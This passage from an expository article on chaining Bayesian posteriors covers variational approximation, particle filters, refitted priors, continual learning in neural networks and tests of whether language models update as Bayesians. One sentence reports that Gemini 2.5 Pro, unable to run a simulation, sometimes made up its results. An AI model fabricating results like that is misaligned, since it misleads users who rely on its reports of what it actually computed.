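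The understatement wouldn't compound if the learner repeated the combined weighing. Minimising KL(q, p) would discard the same connection each time, but it wouldn't shrink a prior that was already independent. After n such readings, the reported variance would be the same as if the learner had approximated only once, at the end. The understatement compounds only if each step shrinks the inherited spread again, as in the halving example. Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a set of points to represent the posterior, might do this. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) reports that the method suffers from "variance collapse", especially with many parameters.

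Variational methods provide a limit on the error they make at each update. They maximise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and the shortfall is exactly KL(q, p). The marginal likelihood can't exceed the maximum likelihood, so KL(q, p) is at most the log of the maximum likelihood minus the lower bound. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half that difference. Wang and Gorodetsky use these facts to bound the total error of variational methods in models with normally distributed measurement errors.

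### Particle filters

A particle filter represents belief by a large set of weighted sample values, called particles. An update multiplies each weight by the likelihood and normalises. The method can represent a posterior of any shape, but a value with no particle has probability zero, and reweighting can't raise it.

Suppose a learner represents a flat prior on a coin's probability of heads by 1,000 evenly spaced particles. After 750 heads in 1,000 tosses, about 55 particles lie within two posterior standard deviations of the mean. After 75,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, about five do. After a hundred million tosses, there are usually none, and nearly all the weight goes to the particle closest to the mean.

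To avoid wasting computation on particles with almost no weight, the filter resamples. It draws a new set from the old one with replacement, in proportion to the weights, and then makes the weights equal. Particles with high weights get several copies, and many others disappear. Resampling loses distinct values even when the data contain no information. If a filter resamples 1,000 equally weighted particles at every step, they all become copies of one original after about 2,000 steps on average.

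When the quantity changes over time, the prediction step moves the copies apart again. For a fixed quantity, the learner has to separate them another way. Adding a little noise to each particle is easy, but it widens the posterior and so discounts old data. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is more accurate. It proposes a nearby value for each particle and accepts or rejects it by a rule that leaves the correct posterior unchanged. That rule uses the likelihood of all the data so far, so the learner must have kept the data or an exact summary of them.

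*Sequential Bayesian diagnosis and prognosis of structural deterioration from measured structural responses* (2026) chains samples in a related way to track damage in structures. The method gives each sample an extra random number and keeps the sample at an update if that number is below a threshold that depends on the likelihood. The conditions get stricter as data arrive, so the samples kept at each update are a subset of the previous ones. This avoids fitting a formula to the samples, but replacements for the discarded samples have to meet the conditions set by all the data, including the old data.

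### Refitting a prior from samples

Statistical programs such as Stan usually produce draws from the posterior rather than a formula for it. To use that posterior as the next prior, the analyst has to fit a density to the draws.

Bob Carpenter (2025), in *chaining bayes priors from posteriors*, tried a method by Chenyang Zhong, Shouxuan Ji and Tian Zheng that puts a small normal distribution with variance h around each posterior draw and uses the average of these distributions as the next prior. Zhong and colleagues had developed a fast way to sample with such priors using only the draws nearest to the current value, but Carpenter coded the whole average in Stan. For a logistic regression with 1,500 observations, the first fit took 2 seconds, and the second, with 10,000 draws as its prior, took 35. The method is therefore practical for a small problem, but these times don't measure how close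 the result is to a joint analysis, and Carpenter leaves open how to choose h to get as close as possible.

The fitted prior has the same mean as the draws, but its variance is larger by h. If h equals the posterior variance, the old data count for only half as much as they should. Adding h at every update has the same effect as assuming random steps of variance h in a Kalman filter, so the estimate eventually stops becoming more precise. One commenter on the post pointed out that the usual methods for choosing h don't account for its use in a prior, where too wide is better than too narrow. The commenter also warned that the number of draws needed grows with the number of parameters, and expected the best methods to be useful up to about 50 parameters.

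*Using Stan to do sequential Bayesian updating* quotes Gaurav Sood's simpler proposal to use a single normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the draws. This needs no choice of h, but it can do badly when the posterior has several peaks, heavy tails or complicated dependence between parameters. In *Using posterior as prior (recursively)*, a contributor to the Stan forum warns that fitting a separate prior to each parameter, which ignores the covariance, can lose the shape of the joint posterior, as the example of the two weights shows. Another discussion there, *Bayes factors for a series of experiments using posteriors as priors*, suggests averaging small normals only when there are fewer than about eight parameters, and says that choosing their widths needs human oversight.

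### An answer that depended on the order of the data

BEHR, the astronomy program whose answers depended on the order of the datasets, estimates hardness ratios for faint X-ray sources. These ratios compare the numbers of photons in different energy bands. Park, Kashyap and colleagues developed the method in *Bayesian Estimation of Hardness Ratios* (2006) because ordinary error calculations fail for weak sources. When a telescope had observed a source several times, astronomers could use the posterior from one observation as the prior for the next. Evans's *Computation of Hardness Ratios using BEHR* (2008) describes such calculations for an automated pipeline, based partly on a routine for propagating priors.

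*ab posteriori ad priori* credits Evans with noticing the order effect. *BEHR update* explains that the BEHR program accepted only gamma distributions as priors, so users replaced each posterior with a gamma distribution that had the same mean and variance. This replacement would be exact if every photon came from the source, but it is only approximate because some photons come from the background and nobody can tell which.

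Approximation can make the order of updates matter, as a small example shows. Suppose the source's photon rate s has the prior density e^(−s), which is a gamma distribution. One observation records 5 photons, of which the background should supply 3 on average. Another, four times as long and with negligible background, records none. If the learner starts with the first observation and replaces the posterior with a matching gamma distribution, the final estimate of s is 0.26. The reverse order gives the exact answer, 0.22, because the posterior after the observation without background is exactly a gamma distribution.

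BEHR's developers fixed the problem by letting the program read a prior from a table. The user divides the range of possible rates into a grid and stores the posterior probability at each point. This works well with one or two parameters, but a grid with 100 points for each of ten parameters would have 10²⁰ entries.

An analyst who still has the data can check for approximation error by running the updates in two orders, since exact updating gives the same answer in any order. With the two weights, minimising KL(q, p) gives 5 for the second object in the original order and 5.97 in the reverse order. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both orders may lead to the same error. Tom Loredo, whom *ab posteriori ad priori* quotes on the theory, adds that if two datasets share a calibration error, as the repeated weighings did, the analyst may need to combine them before averaging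 over that error.

### Going back to the data

An answer in the Stan forum thread *Concept of Bayesian Updating in Modelling* recommends exact chaining only when the posterior has a closed formula, and otherwise fitting the old and new data together. (Chaining is also exact with a short list of hypotheses, since the learner can store a probability for each.) Fitting all the data together removes the inherited error because the analysis starts again from the original prior. If the likelihood depends on the data only through a few totals, such as the numbers of heads and tails, the learner can store those totals instead of the data.

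Refitting to all the data after every observation takes a lot of computation, but the learner can refit occasionally and chain updates in between. One schedule is to refit whenever the amount of data has doubled. The refits then process fewer than twice as many observations in total as the learner has collected, and each refit removes the errors accumulated since the last. The 2015 trust-region paper uses a baseline that requires less computation, repeatedly drawing a large random batch from the stored data and fitting the model to it.

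*Streaming Variational Bayes* also points out that the batches need not form a chain. If they are independent given θ, then

posterior from all batches ∝ original prior × product over batches of (posterior from that batch alone / original prior)

The learner can approximate each batch's posterior separately, starting from the original prior each time, so an error in one approximation doesn't affect the others. However, each batch's approximation then has to be accurate where the combined posterior is concentrated, which may be far from the peak of that batch's own posterior.

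Expectation propagation, which Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, addresses this by revisiting old approximations. It stores an approximate likelihood for each batch, and the current posterior is the original prior times all of them. To revisit a batch, the learner:

1. divides the current posterior by that batch's approximate likelihood;
2. multiplies by the batch's exact likelihood;
3. finds the distribution in the convenient family with the same mean and variance;
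4. divides this by the result of step 1 to get the batch's new approximate likelihood.

With the two weights, a single pass leaves the second object at 5 ± 0.71. Revisiting the combined reading, now that the first object is known to weigh about 4, changes this to 5.97 ± 0.14, which matches the exact answer. In general, the method repeats such passes until the estimates stop changing. It isn't guaranteed to converge, and the result is usually still an approximation. Revisiting a batch also requires its exact likelihood, so the learner can't discard the data.

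*Scalable Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference of Free Energy Landscapes and Emission Functions* (2026) analyses an iterative method that, after j passes, gives exactly the sequential answer for the first j batches. For any later batch, the remaining error is at most the sum of the changes to its answer in the remaining passes. If these changes shrink quickly enough, the learner can estimate that sum from the latest change and stop early.

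## Sequential Bayesian learning in neural networks

A neural network calculates its outputs using numerical weights, often millions of them. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the current data. If tasks arrive one after another, training on a new task overwrites weights that earlier tasks relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the effort to learn a series of tasks without it.

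Retraining on all the data would prevent the loss, but the old data may be gone. *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2019) gives the examples of a hospital that may not want to keep patient records indefinitely and a quadcopter that collects too much data for complete retraining.

Chaining seems well suited to this problem. Each setting of the weights is a hypothesis θ, and the posterior after the first task favours weights that perform it well. Using that posterior as the prior for the second task produces a posterior that favours weights that perform both well. If the tasks' data are independent given the weights, the final posterior is the joint posterior for all the tasks. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) surveys methods based on this idea.

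A common test, Split MNIST, divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks: 0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on. In the easiest version, the network is given the pair a digit comes from and only has to choose between the two. In a harder version, it must classify any digit as even or odd, and in the hardest, class-incremental learning, it must identify the digit.

### Two early approximations

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over a large network's weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, approximates it with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, θ*. On the next task, the network minimises

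log loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information about weight i in the old data, and λ controls how much the old task counts. With λ = 1, the second term is the negative logarithm of the normal approximation, apart from a constant. Moving a weight by 0.1 from its old value adds 0.5 to this term if its Fisher information is 100, but only 0.005 if it is 1, so training mostly changes weights that mattered little for the old task.

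EWC ignores correlations between weights because a full Fisher matrix for a million weights would have 10¹² entries. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) compares EWC with a version that uses the full matrix by training a small network with 64 units in each of two hidden layers.

Variational continual learning (VCL), from Cuong Nguyen and colleagues in 2018, replaces the single setting of the weights with a distribution Q and minimises

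(log loss on the new task, averaged over Q) + KL(Q, previous Q)

Bayes' rule minimises the same expression over all distributions, but VCL requires Q to give each weight an independent normal distribution, which tends to understate the spread. Newer methods still use penalties of this kind. For example, *Learning to Evolve* (2025) applies one to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities.

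### A test with better posteriors

When a single output layer serves all the tasks in Split MNIST, VCL forgets old tasks almost as badly as plain gradient descent does. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues tested whether VCL's crude approximation of the posterior caused this in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023). They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the slope of the posterior and, if run for long enough, draws samples from the exact posterior.

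Kessler and colleagues used five tasks, each of which involved separating circles from squares on a plane. The boundary continued further to the right in each task. Their network had two layers and ten hidden units. After each task, they fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

The network reached a test accuracy of 1.0 when trained on all five tasks together, so some settings of the weights could solve all of them. The chained version still forgot earlier tasks. It did little better than VCL with a single output layer and clearly worse than VCL with a separate output layer for each task. A second set of five tasks gave similar results.

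Kessler and colleagues blame the fitted density. Their checks suggested that the sampler had converged, and draws from the mixture performed as well on the current task as the original samples. They conclude that the mixture removed probability from regions of the weights that the next task needed. An invented example shows how an approximation can pass such a check and still cause forgetting:

| Weights that solve | Exact probability after task 1 | Fitted probability | Likelihood of the task 2 data |
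|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 only | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Both tasks | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 |
| Task 2 only | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 |

Ten thousand samples would usually include no weights that solve both tasks, so the approximation is fitted without any samples of such weights. The exact and approximate priors for task 2 are only a millionth apart in total variation distance. But after task 2, the exact posterior puts nearly all its probability on weights that solve both tasks, while the approximate posterior puts nearly all of its probability on weights that solve only the second.

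The diagnosis rests largely on ruling out other explanations, but it is plausible because exact chaining would have reached the joint posterior. The experiment therefore doesn't count against the recursion, though it shows how accurate the stored posterior has to be, even for a tiny network. Kessler and colleagues also tried normalising flows, a more flexible way to fit a density, but these made the sampling unstable. Even a perfect posterior helps only if one setting of the weights can perform every task. Otherwise, exact updating averages across the tasks, as the fixed-level learner did after the jump.

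### Separate outputs and stored examples

VCL's success with separate output layers, or heads, is weak evidence that chaining posteriors works. Each head belongs to one task, so later training can't overwrite it, but the network has to know which head to use. Bayes' rule doesn't require separate heads or knowledge of which task is being performed. Kessler and colleagues attribute VCL's retention of earlier tasks to the heads, because VCL with separate heads outperformed the more accurate posteriors.

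Farquhar and Gal had already made a similar criticism of stored examples. VCL is often used with a coreset, a small sample of data from each old task. Farquhar and Gal compared VCL alone, VCL with 40 stored digits per task, and a method that restarts from the original prior for each task and trains on the stored and current data. On Split MNIST with a single head, the last two did equally well, so the chained prior had contributed nothing. But on Permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels in a new way, VCL did well without a coreset, while training on the coreset from the original prior did poorly.

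Farquhar and Gal call methods such as EWC and VCL prior-focused. They propose likelihood-focused methods, which return to the original prior and estimate the likelihood of the old data from stored or artificial examples. Their own method trains a generator on each old task and mixes its images with the new data. It clearly outperformed VCL on single-head Split MNIST. Its uncertainty was low for datasets it had seen and high for the others, whereas VCL's uncertainty didn't distinguish them after the first task.

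Kessler and colleagues' method, ProtoCL, uses an ordinary network to convert each image into a point and applies exact Bayesian updating only to the centre of each class. With 200 stored examples per task, ProtoCL averaged 94% accuracy on class-incremental Split MNIST, compared with 33% for VCL and 53% for VCL with a coreset. Its accuracy was only 56% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 24% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

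More recent comparisons also favour keeping data. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) includes EWC and DER++, a 2020 method that replays stored examples along with the network's earlier outputs for them. Average accuracies, with the smaller of two memory sizes for DER++, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 76.7% | 29.9% | 16.6% |
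| EWC | 71.1% | 35.0% | 24.1% |
| DER++ | 84.8% | 67.0% | 56.2% |

Methods that store no past data sometimes perform well. In a Split MNIST comparison in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026), Synaptic Intelligence averaged 97% accuracy over the five tasks, against 76% for plain training and 34% for EWC. Like EWC, Synaptic Intelligence penalises changes to important weights, but it measures importance by how much each weight helped to reduce the loss during training. The large gap between these similar penalties suggests that results depend heavily on the measure of importance, the tuning and the test, so a single benchmark isn't enough to judge how well prior-focused methods work.

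### Forgetting as inconsistency

Accuracy on old tasks, the usual measure of forgetting, can mislead because new data may improve a network's old answers and so hide a loss, or may give the network good reason to change them. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, define forgetting without reference to old tasks or correct answers. Their definition uses a copy of the learner, which generates data from the learner's predictions about future data, trains on that data as if it were real, and predicts again. Averaged over many runs, the new predictions should equal the old ones, because the generated data contains no information that the learner didn't already have. If they differ, the updates have lost information. Sanati and colleagues define the propensity to forget as the divergence between the two sets of predictions after k such updates.

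An exact Bayesian learner has a propensity of zero, by the martingale property. At Beta(8,4), the probability that the next two tosses are both heads is 2/3 × 9/13 = 0.462. After one imagined toss, the probability that the following two are both heads is 0.495 if the imagined toss is a head and 0.396 if it is a tail. The average of these, weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, is still 0.462.

A learner might store only an estimate of the probability of heads and move it a tenth of the way towards each result, counting a head as 1 and a tail as 0. At an estimate of 0.5, this learner gives two heads a probability of 0.25. An imagined toss moves the estimate to 0.55 or 0.45, and the probability of two heads, averaged over those two cases, becomes 0.2525. The average forecast for a single toss is still 0.5, so the inconsistency appears only in predictions about several tosses.

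Sanati and colleagues measured the propensity over up to 40 updates. In a linear regression, an exact posterior was self-consistent regardless of the order of the observations, while independent normal approximations and gradient descent were not. Small neural networks had a positive propensity in regression, classification and generative modelling, even when the data source never changed. In a classification test with two tasks in sequence, the propensity rose sharply when the task changed.

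In some regression experiments, the networks that learned fastest had a moderate propensity to forget, rather than the lowest. Sanati and colleagues conclude that deep learning needs forgetting to adapt efficiently. Their evidence is limited for such a strong conclusion, because it comes from small networks in which forgetting and learning speed varied together. The conclusion also can't apply to all learners, since an exact Bayesian learner adapts without forgetting.

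A learner's accuracy on an earlier task can fall even when the new measure, its propensity to forget, is zero. For example, a learner that uses Bayes' rule to fit one average to two different tasks gets worse at the first while learning the second. Kessler and colleagues count this as forgetting, but the learner's propensity to forget is zero because the change is a justified response to the data under its model. Someone who never revises a false belief also has a propensity of zero. The measure therefore detects information lost through faulty updating, but not whether the model suits the tasks.

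### Language models and the martingale property

A language model can also learn without changing its weights. It predicts new cases better when its context, the text it is given as input, includes examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, and several have proposed that it amounts to Bayesian updating. If they are right and the order of the examples doesn't matter, the model must satisfy the martingale property, which means that adding its own predictions to the data should not, on average, change its forecast.

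Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In one experiment, a model read 50 coin tosses and generated either 25 or 100 more. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 often did not. Models left that range more often over 100 tosses and when the data were normally distributed numbers. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty fell more slowly than it should have as the amount of data grew.

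Those models are all old now, but later work found similar drift in answers to ordinary questions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. *Position* (2025) describes the same pattern in networks trained for Bayesian prediction, whose uncertainty shrinks slightly over the first few steps and then stabilises.

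Probabilities can settle without being accurate. On a test of common sense, Llama's accuracy was 78% when asked directly but 50% when Kim and colleagues used the long run of its repeated answers. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt beforehand reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%. Training the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones also reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

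### Attention as Bayesian estimation

Language models combine information from their context using a calculation called attention. For each position in the text, the model compares a query vector q with a key vector kⱼ for every position j it can draw on. It gives position j a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the dimension of q and kⱼ, and uses these weights to average the positions' value vectors.

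Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, building on earlier work, sets out when these weights are posterior probabilities. Suppose that one unknown position is the source of the needed information, as when "it" refers to one of two earlier nouns. If the source is j, suppose the query is normally distributed around kⱼ with variance √d in each direction. Expanding the squared distance gives a likelihood proportional to

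exp(q·kⱼ/√d) × exp(−|kⱼ|²/(2√d))

The first factor is the attention weight before normalisation. The second disappears if all keys have the same length and the prior is uniform, or if the prior favours longer keys by exactly enough to cancel the effect of their length. In either case, the output of attention is the posterior mean of the values.

This interpretation is possible, but it isn't evidence about what trained models have learned. Any set of positive weights can be a posterior under some prior and likelihood, and here the prior for unequal keys is chosen to make the match exact. Chedid also stresses that a posterior mean can lose information needed for prediction. For example, equal chances of +1 and −1 have the same mean as a value known to be 0. The hypotheses are about which part of the text to use, so the result doesn't imply that the model correctly updates an estimate of a coin's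 bias.

Experiments provide more direct support in narrow cases. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews controlled tests in which small networks of this type approximated exact Bayesian predictions. It points out that these results don't make gradient descent a form of conditioning over the weights.

### What current models do

Recent models are much more likely to update correctly when they can work through the calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and gave models the prior, the likelihoods and the results of up to six experiments. Without a reasoning step, all five open models were far from the correct posterior. They ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true family than an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the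 correct posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout.

In a harder version without a closed formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but could not run one, and sometimes made up results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian.

Other tests are less favourable. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) found that larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities over several turns of conversation, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports simulated trials in which weak evidence after strong evidence sharply lowered the models' probability of convicting. The models' answers depended on the order of the evidence even when they were prompted to update as Bayesians.

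Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models track how much evidence a belief is based on. A model read either a record of 64 coin tosses or a count of their heads and tails, followed by 16 new tosses. A Bayesian would treat the record and the count as equivalent and give the old evidence four times as much weight as the new. Li and colleagues calculated the weight each model gave the old evidence, measured in tosses, from how far its estimates moved.

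Nine open models gave the 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when they saw them as a record, and between 9 and 151 when they saw them as a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no more accurate than those with 8 billion. The wording of the question also affected the results. Like the learner who can't tell Beta(2,1) from Beta(20,10), these models could make the same forecast from two equivalent texts and then respond differently to the same new data.

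The errors nearly disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Three of the open models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. As a result, they weighted the 64 tosses as 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw a summary or the record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

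Li and colleagues suggest that the open models re-estimate the strength of the evidence from the text each time rather than keeping a running count. To test this, they altered the internal activity of two 8-billion-parameter models so that the models made the forecast a different record would have produced. Sixteen new tosses largely erased the change, while an irrelevant passage of the same length did not. A model that rereads its whole context isn't really using each posterior as the next prior, but it has to do so when a summary replaces the original record, as happens when a long conversation no longer fits in the context. Li and colleagues conclude that such a summary should preserve the amount of evidence as well as the current estimate, and that stating the counts helps only if the model calculates with them.
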